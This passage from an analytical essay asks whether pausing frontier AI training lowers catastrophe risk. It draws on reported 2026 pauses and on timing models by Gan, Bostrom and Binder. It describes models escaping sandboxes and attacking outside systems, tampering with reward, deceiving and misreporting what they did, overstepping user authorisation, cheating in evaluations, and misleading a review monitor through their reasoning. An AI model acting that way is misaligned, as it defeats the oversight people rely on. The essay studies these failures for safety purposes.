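Companies can also ease the shortage by moving people. In spring 2026, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. The company didn't have to wait for new specialists to finish their training, so part of the earlier shortage came from its priorities. But retraining a product engineer to secure a network is easier than retraining one to work out why a model reasons in a biased way.

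Commercial pressure is a more serious problem for the iteration argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI never gave its superintelligence alignment team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised, and note that the company disbanded the team in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If the same pressures continued during a slowdown, companies might spend much of the extra time on products or on preparing the next advance.

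A slowdown could also hold back safety research. If a general loss of funding halved the pace of both safety and capability research, researchers would have no more safety knowledge at each level of capability than before. The slower path would be no safer, as in the earlier table, where knowledge rose in line with capability. Any state hazard would make it more dangerous.

If a pause ends only when certain safety work is complete, the company has a commercial reason to finish that work, because it wants to resume training. In the spring reassignment, Anthropic gave each team strict criteria to meet before its members could return to their previous jobs. Wanting to resume training can also tempt a company to declare the work finished too soon, especially if it sets the criteria itself.

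### What OpenAI did with its pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for safety reasons. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of the iteration argument, although most of what outsiders know about them comes from the two companies.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. OpenAI took these steps after its models broke out of a controlled test and gained access to outside systems in July, and after early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*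 (2026).

Engineers used the time to separate risky programs from the internet and from one another. Automatic monitoring had focused on the activities OpenAI considered most dangerous, and they extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity being watched, and this extra use continues after the pause.

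OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in 56 percent of tests in one simulation based on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

These results compare two different models, not the same model with and without the work done during the pause. OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of research, some of which involved changing pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Two weeks of work in August therefore cannot account for all of Astra's behaviour. Even if a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3 percent, and a test built around a known failure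 may miss a new one.

Another failure followed within weeks, in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

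Outside checks took longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

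Safety also proved difficult to carry over from one model to the next. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. It had improved in other ways, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions that it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. The two changes may be related, since a model that persists for longer has more chances to overstep its instructions.

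Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. The tests caught the new failures before release and the company acted on them, as the iteration argument recommends. But the methods that had worked for Astra only partly worked for its successor, so safety knowledge may go out of date faster than Gan's model assumes.

### What Anthropic did with its pauses

After its own incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside evaluations of hacking abilities for its unreleased models for several weeks. It built a monitor that automatically blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also adapted the monitor for training. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better version of the monitor.

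In later tests, Anthropic recreated the most serious incident as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems. The real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour. One type of monitor that reviews records afterwards missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to accept that nothing real was at stake.

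The best evidence that Anthropic's repairs mattered comes from an experiment with faulty environments like those it had removed in the spring. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several models that Anthropic had released.

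This experiment comes closer to a controlled comparison than anything else from the 2026 pauses. It supports the view that removing faulty environments makes models safer, but gives little idea of how much, because the experimental model trained on a set chosen for its faults, whereas the environments Anthropic flagged in the spring were only part of its normal mix. The experiment also doesn't show that the repairs required a pause, though freezing the environments for a month presumably made them easier to rebuild.

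Neither company's results can be converted into a fall in the probability of catastrophe, because no catastrophe has occurred to provide a baseline rate and the tests cover only some of the ways one might happen. The expected effect of such short pauses is also small. At the rate in Gan's scenario, two extra weeks of safety research would reduce later hazard by about 4 percent. A change of that size would be very hard to detect when a new model can differ from the last by 50 percentage points on a single test.

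### A longer delay

Anthropic's next delay was longer and did not follow an incident. Avery Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The number of fixes is a better measure of effort than of safety, because it does not show how many vulnerabilities remain or how serious the fixed ones were.

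The delay freed people for safety work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller experiments continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original or the new start date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

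In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage that describes six weeks as very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Carlsmith calls using up such an advantage "burning a lead". A company that does this alone has only as much time as its lead.

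In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI.

As a rough guide, researchers in Gan's scenario would need a pause of nearly five years to reduce the risk of the takeoff period from 75 percent to 1 percent, if each month removed 8.3 percent of later hazard. This estimate leaves out any danger during the pause and assumes that researchers could keep learning at the same rate for five years from the models they already had.

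## Whether safety research needs stronger models to learn from

The main challenge to the iteration argument is that safety knowledge may come from studying each new and stronger model. If so, it grows with capability, and waiting between models does little to increase it. A five-year pause would give researchers five years to study the same models, and if they learned most of what there was to learn in the first year, the other four would add little.

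### Learning by the month and learning by the model

Safety knowledge probably grows in both ways, so we can write its growth as

growth of S per month = m + c·v.

Here m is what researchers learn each month even if AI stops advancing, c is what they learn from each unit of capability gained, and v is the number of units gained per month. Dividing the monthly growth of S, m + cv, by v gives its growth per unit of capability, m/v + c. Halving the pace doubles m/v and leaves c unchanged. A slower pace therefore gives researchers more time to learn at each level of capability, just as it gives state hazard more time to accumulate.

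If c is zero, learning depends only on time, and a one-year pause adds 12m to S. If m is zero, learning depends only on new capability, and neither a pause nor a slowdown adds to S at any capability level.

In the earlier example with step hazard only, S reached 0.9 over an 18-month passage. Stretching the passage to 36 months cut the risk from 48 to 37 percent if knowledge grew with time, and had no effect if it grew with capability. Suppose instead that half the learning at the 18-month pace comes from time and half from capability, so that m is 0.025 and c is 0.45. The 36-month passage then has a risk of 42 percent. If there is also a state hazard of 0.01 a month, slowing down lowers the risk only from 54 to 53 percent, and would raise it if less than about 38 percent of the learning at the 18-month pace came from time. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that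 a slower pace can fail to reduce risk even when researchers learn something every month.

The two kinds of learning can also be connected, because a new model gives researchers something to study but studying it takes time. Suppose they find half of what remains to be learned from a model every four months. They would have learned 41 percent of the total after three months, 65 percent after six months, 88 percent after a year and 98 percent after two years. Releasing models every six months instead of every three would then help a lot, but going from one year to two would help very little. Researchers can keep studying a model after its successor arrives, but those findings come too late to make the move to that successor safer.

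### The case against holding researchers to weaker models

Opponents of a pause made this argument in 2023, after an open letter called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. They agreed that safety depends on finding and fixing failures, but argued that a pause would hinder this work by limiting researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. They thought GPT-4 already did most of what its users wanted, so more work on it would reveal little about how stronger systems fail.

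Opponents of a pause also pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI system to experiment on and instead wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, later acknowledged that its main efforts had not succeeded. Once large language models existed, researchers learned to turn them into usable assistants by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Opponents expected that in another period without new models, progress would stall again and untested theories would become accepted wisdom. In the formula, they thought m was close to zero and c was large.

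This history is weaker evidence than it appears. Researchers before 2020 had no modern models, whereas researchers during a pause now would have systems that can write software and break into computer networks. The theoretical work may also have failed because the problem is hard, not because the time was useless. And some researchers doubt that training on human judgements was as large an advance as it seemed, since a model can learn to act like a pleasant assistant without acquiring the goals its developers intended. If they are right, c is smaller than the history suggests.

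Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gan reads this as a claim that a month of safety research now achieves much more than it used to. He considers that a reason for optimism, but not a number a regulator could rely on.

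Amodei's claim implies that m rises with capability, so better models make each later month of research more valuable. This fits neither extreme of the formula, but Gan's equation for safety knowledge allows for it. If Amodei is right, the low value of a month in 2023 is no argument against slowing down today. A month may be more valuable still with future models, though, which affects when to delay.

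How much researchers need new models also depends on what they are working on. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei hopes companies would use the time to improve their operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Companies can fix a faulty internet connection, like the one behind Anthropic's July incidents, without a stronger model. Interpretability researchers can spend years studying a model that already exists. But researchers cannot properly check a test for a new form of deception until a model is capable of that deception.

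Safety researchers also seem to have plenty of work left to do on current models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". If so, a shortage of researchers limits safety research more than a shortage of new models does, and extra months would be useful.

Researchers can sometimes study a future problem with the models they already have. For example, people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To imitate this, researchers train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisors. The imitation is imperfect, since a weak model may make different mistakes from a person, but it does not require building a superhuman system first.

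### Whether fixes carry over to stronger models

Studying current models protects people later only if the findings still apply to stronger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this for ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak".

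AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce each failure in a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on the larger models. The methods also reduced the target behaviour in almost every comparison using the testing tool Petri. Variety in the original tests mattered, because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

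Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the small model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. Models far behind the frontier therefore still had room for large improvements. This supports the view that researchers have more to learn from existing models, although a much stronger model found these improvements.

The evidence for transfer covers only a narrow range of model sizes. Even a model 4.7 times as large as these is small compared with the most capable systems. The recipe carried over, but someone still had to apply it to each larger model and check the result. This works for failures that researchers already know about, but Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test, yet become dangerous in their successors. Researchers do learn about such failures as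 models become more capable.

They also did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because Anthropic's reward hacking problems arose during reinforcement learning. At the frontier, the methods that had worked for OpenAI's Astra did not prevent GPT-6.1 Astra from behaving more deceptively.

If safety findings only partly carry over to stronger models, early research gives less protection later. Suppose a 12-month pause adds 0.6 to S, enough to cut later hazard by 45 percent. If half that knowledge is out of date by the time AI reaches its most dangerous levels, the pause cuts hazard at those levels by only 26 percent. Poor transfer therefore weakens the case for an early pause more than the case for a pause shortly before AI reaches those levels.

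### AI systems as safety researchers

Stronger models can also do safety research. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. A pause stops these models from improving, but researchers keep the ones they already have.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, four agents first reviewed the existing research on a failure. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the results so far, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

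For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed methods for the same benchmarks. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

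The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They could see their scores and try again, while the human researchers submitted an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. Any method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall, which is harsh on untested ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

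The agents' advantage looks especially large when they are compared with the average human proposal. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20 percent, but the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. They do not treat the results as a direct contest between agents and people.

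Another experiment was closer to what AI companies may soon want to do, which is to use a model to help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65 percent on the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

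The released model had much broader training, whereas Sonnet 5 worked only on those ten failures and used Petri audits to guide its search. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap of less than two months' progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The result shows that a slightly weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but it provides little evidence about much larger gaps.

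Automated research also brings its own risks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none became a reported result. But the count covers only the cheating they detected, and they acknowledge that an agent more determined to maximise its score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

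Honest mistakes could do more damage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it was not. If they believed S was 1.8 and it was really 0.9, the true hazard would be about 2.5 times what they thought.

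Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures with established tests. They state this limit in their paper's title with the word "well-characterized", but the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits it.

### Whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capability work

The effect of AI assistance on risk depends on how much it speeds up safety research and capability research. Suppose it makes both ten times faster. The 18-month passage then takes 1.8 months, but safety researchers add 0.5 to S each month instead of 0.05, so S still reaches 0.9. With step hazard only, the risk is still 48 percent. The ratio of safety work to capability work is therefore a better measure of how well prepared people are than the number of months.

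If AI makes capability research ten times faster but safety research only five times faster, S reaches 0.45 and the risk rises to 55 percent. If AI speeds up safety research twice as much as capability research, S reaches 1.8 and the risk falls to 37 percent, the same as if the original passage had taken twice as long. These figures assume that all the work speeds up, although outside reviews and legislation probably would not.

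There is little evidence about the actual ratio. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help the people developing new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But safety researchers write code too, so this figure does not show which kind of research gained more. It also does not mean that research became five times faster, since researchers still have to choose experiments and interpret the results.

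One reason to expect capability research to gain more is that its results are often easier to measure. Researchers can check whether a program runs or count how many mathematics problems a model solves. AI agents can try many ideas, test them this way, and keep what works. It is much harder to measure whether a model would remain honest in a situation nobody has foreseen.

Safety experiments may also become slower as models improve. Agents could test about 150 methods for a single failure in 48 hours because each trial needed only 30 minutes of training. But some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. If each trial took two days, five agents could finish only five trials in the same 48 hours, and running 150 would take 96 times as much computing time. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

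Still, much safety work is measurable. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. AI may speed up the repair of known failures about as much as it speeds up capability research, while the search for unknown failures falls behind. The safety of the next system would then depend increasingly on that search, which is also the part of safety work that benchmarks measure least well.

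The ratio also depends on how companies use their computing power. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed uses 50 percent of it for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. He describes an example rule from the AI Futures Project that would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Safety research would then get at least five times as much computing power as capability research, instead of a tenth as much. Even if AI helped capability researchers more, they would have far less computing power to make use of that help.

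However, knowledge would not grow in proportion to computing power. With their usual 5 percent of the company's computing power, safety researchers in Gan's scenario take about eight months to halve the hazard. With all of it, they would take 2.9 months, so 20 times the computing power makes them less than three times as fast. Gan assumed these diminishing returns rather than measuring them. More computing power would also do little about errors that nobody can detect.

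A regulator would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Training on human judgements made models less harmful, but it also made them more useful and easier to sell. A company could call such work safety research and use the reserved computing power to keep improving its products.

Another way to change the ratio is to limit which models capability researchers can use. Lifland discusses Amodei's proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. As worded, the proposal lets safety researchers use the new model immediately, so they would have a better model than capability researchers for two or three months. Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

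## What waiting costs, and when another month stops paying

Delay gives safety researchers time, but people stay exposed to danger in the meantime. The size of that danger depends on what we count. Gan counts only the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A fuller account would add misuse of existing AI systems and the existential risks that a safe, more capable AI could reduce. Some would also add deaths from disease and old age that such an AI might prevent.

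### Danger that continues during a delay

Companies keep running their existing models during a pause, and each month of use gives a model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. In Gan's scenario, this state hazard is about 0.002 a month at the start of the takeoff period and 0.60 a month at the end, even after allowing for what safety researchers have learned by then. A month of waiting is therefore about 250 times as dangerous at the end as at the start.

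People can also misuse models that nobody has lost control of. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper by Nick Bostrom, describes how AI systems could, shortly before superintelligence arrives, help more people make biological weapons or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war. These systems might also speed up medical research, but new treatments need long clinical trials, so Bostrom expects any sudden change in death rates to be for the worse.

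Delay also prolongs risks unrelated to AI, if a safe superintelligence would have reduced them. Ord estimates the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century. At that rate, a year's delay would add only about 0.001 percentage points of risk, even if superintelligence could remove the nuclear risk entirely.

Delay does much more harm if AI could prevent ordinary deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of everyone alive. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If so, many of the people who die during each year of delay could have been saved.

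### Do the 2026 incidents count by the month or by the model?

In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the internet or to outside systems. These incidents are weaker evidence about state hazard than they might seem, because they happened during testing or development, not customer use.

If the July incidents came from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knew, they fall under what Gan treats as step hazard, the danger added by each new model, and a pause would prevent more of them. But researchers looking for failures during a pause have to run existing models, often in the same kinds of exercise that led to those incidents. Those tests add danger for as long as they continue, even if no stronger model appears.

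The number of incidents alone doesn't show whether danger accumulates per month or per new model. Suppose a company has three incidents in six months, during which it introduces two new models. That is half an incident a month, or one and a half per model. If the company then stopped building new models for six months but kept testing the old ones, we would expect three more incidents at the monthly rate and none at the per-model rate.

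The pauses of 2026 were too short for this comparison. At half an incident a month, there is about an 80 percent chance of seeing none in two weeks, so two weeks without an incident would tell us very little. The companies also improved their monitoring and cut off some internet access during the pauses, which could have reduced incidents both per month and per unit of capability. And a period that seems free of incidents may have had some that went unnoticed, since Anthropic took about seven months to notice one from January.

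None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so we cannot use them to estimate either hazard. They do show that a model can affect outside systems before its developer releases it, so keeping a dangerous model in the laboratory does not guarantee safety.

### The condition for one more month

Suppose developers pause for a month and then pass through each later level of capability at the same pace as they would have without the pause. Let m be how much the month of research adds to safety knowledge, and let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, both state and step. Let w be the month's state hazard, after allowing for what researchers already know.

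The extra knowledge multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m). When m is small, this removes a share of about m, so the month saves m × A. It costs w, because people spend another month with the current model. The month lowers the total risk if

m × A > w.

In Gan's scenario, m is 0.086. The table applies the condition at three points, assuming computing power stays constant during the pause. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period if developers pause for 12 months at that point, compared with 75 percent without a pause.

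| Point in the takeoff period | Hazard still ahead (A) | Gain from a month (m × A) | Cost of the month (w) | Risk with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 40% |
| Halfway in capability (month 15.1) | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 67% |
| Three quarters in capability (month 17.0) | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | 90% |

These figures follow from the scenario's judgements and assumptions, so they illustrate the condition and are not estimates of the real danger.

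The gain from waiting another month shrinks because new knowledge has less hazard left to reduce. The harm rises faster because each later model is more dangerous to live with. Gan finds that the harm begins to exceed the gain at month 15.9, when AI has covered a little under 60 percent of the capability range and only two months of full-speed development remain. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, safety knowledge grows about twice as fast and the turning point moves to month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, the turning point comes at month 14.8.

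The result depends on the assumption that half the hazard at full speed is state hazard. If the share were below about 15 percent, another month of waiting would still be worthwhile at the three-quarter point. Whether a late pause would help therefore depends partly on whether incidents should be counted by the month or by the model.

Gan also shows that, under these assumptions, if pausing for one month lowers the total risk, each further month of pausing lowers it too. Each month's learning reduces the danger of waiting in the same proportion as the danger still ahead, so the balance between them never changes. In practice, researchers would probably learn less each month from the same models. If m starts at 0.086 and halves every four months, a pause at the start of the takeoff period would keep lowering the total risk for about 23 months, but a pause at the halfway point would do so for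 only three.

Waiting is worth more if danger continues after the takeoff period. Gan describes two such cases, both still with a 75 percent total risk at full speed. In the first, a quarter of the hazard comes after that period. At the three-quarter point, another month of waiting gains 0.072 but loses 0.138, so it is still not worthwhile.

In the other case, state hazard continues at its final level after the takeoff period and falls only as researchers learn more. Another month at the three-quarter point then has a benefit of 0.109 and a harm of 0.031, and waiting remains worthwhile until the end of the takeoff period. The most dangerous models will be in use for a long time, so it is worth learning more before building them.

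### Waiting for a safer launch

A simpler model treats the creation of superintelligence as a single launch that can happen now or later. Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a minimal version, published in 2021. The world faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, d, until the launch. An aligned system then ends all danger, while a misaligned one causes human extinction. The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the safe outcome, so deaths that do not threaten humanity's survival do not count.

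If r is the risk of a launch in year t, the chance of reaching safety is

e^(−dt) × (1 − r).

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional yearly increase in the chance of a safe launch is greater than d. If safety research reduces r at a continuous rate a, waiting stops being worthwhile when r has fallen to d/(a + d).

Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent risk, safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year, and waiting carries a background risk of 0.1 percent a year. The best time to launch is in about 29 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. The total risk, including the danger of waiting, is about 4 percent instead of 20. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, the best time to launch is in about eight years, at a launch risk of about 9 percent.

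The second case might describe a government that fears a nuclear war. Such a war could destroy the country without ending humanity, so a government that cares mainly about its own survival would accept a more dangerous launch than is best for everyone.

Gan notes that his condition for waiting another month also compares the safety gained with the exposure. In the first example, waiting stops being worthwhile when the yearly rate of improvement, about 0.1, times the remaining risk of 0.01 equals the background risk of 0.001. But the background risk in Binder's model stays the same however advanced AI becomes, while the danger in Gan's scenario comes from the AI systems themselves and grows with their capability.

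### Bostrom's model of life expectancy

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. He asks what would give people alive today the longest and best lives, rather than what would maximise humanity's chance of survival.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. People would live longer on average with an immediate launch than with no launch at all, unless the risk of failure exceeded 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33 percent.

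Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Until the launch, 1 in 40 people die each year. On these assumptions, waiting pays only while the risk is above

34 / (35 + 1,400a),

where a is again the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table gives this threshold for four rates of progress, followed by the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

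| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait if risk is 20% today | If 50% today | If 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress tend to favour short delays. When progress is slow, a year of waiting buys little safety while people continue to die, so the model accepts a high risk. When progress is fast, it pays to wait until the risk is very low, but that does not take long. The long delays come in between, or when the risk starts very high. (One figure in Bostrom's own table seems to be a mistake. It gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, but his assumptions imply about 31.)

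Other assumptions about value change the waiting times moderately. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, and falls to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good. If each extra year of life also matters less the longer someone lives, the best wait is 8.4 years. A launch then would still have about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

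Assuming that everyone has the same death rate also overstates the harm of a short delay. A rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, is about three times the share of people who currently die each year. The average person may have 40 years left, but most of the deaths come later in that period. At a launch risk of 20 percent, Bostrom's figures imply that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. With the current death rate, about 0.5 points would be enough.

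The average also hides conflicts between people's interests. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to benefit from a later launch, while a healthy young person has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom's advice changes if safety progress speeds up at a particular stage. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once developers have a system they could launch, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. He expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns, since researchers will try the most promising ideas first.

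In one example, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year for five years after that. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after reaching AGI. This pause covers both periods of rapid progress, which together cut the risk nearly in half.

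If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the model would be to skip the five years of slower progress and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch AGI 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice does not hold for every starting risk, since at a starting risk of 80 percent the best launch date in this example is still 2.2 years after AGI would have arrived by default.

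This is almost the reverse of what Gan's scenario recommends. Bostrom assumes that the danger from AI comes at launch, so a finished system adds no danger while researchers study it. In Gan's scenario, having a very capable model is itself dangerous, so a pause near the end increases the risk. The 2026 incidents count against Bostrom's assumption, because they happened before release, during the kinds of activity that would take place in his pause. He does consider a case in which the general death rate doubles once AGI exists. With a starting risk of 20 percent, that shortens the best pause in his example from about nine months to less than four.

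To test the idea that later safety research might be more valuable, Gan also assumes that such research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9.2, but AI has still covered less than a fifth of the capability range by that month. Starting then instead of immediately lowers the risk from 30 to 27 percent. Pausing much closer to the end would be best only if a nearly finished system were much less dangerous to keep than Gan assumes.

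A fixed launch date is also a poor plan if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to the model and makes the launch decision depend on their results. In one example, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk.

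### Whose interests count

The main objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. If extinction matters mainly because it would prevent all the lives that could have followed, even a small rise in the risk of extinction far outweighs a year of ordinary deaths. Binder's model covers this case. With a launch risk of 20 percent today and progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait is eight months in Bostrom's model and about 29 years in Binder's, if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Most of that difference comes from whether future generations are counted.

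One critic compares two choices. The first carries a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives a very long life. The second kills 97 percent of people for certain and gives the rest very long lives. The two have equal value in Bostrom's simplest model, yet most people would find the second appalling. The critic argues that the first is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

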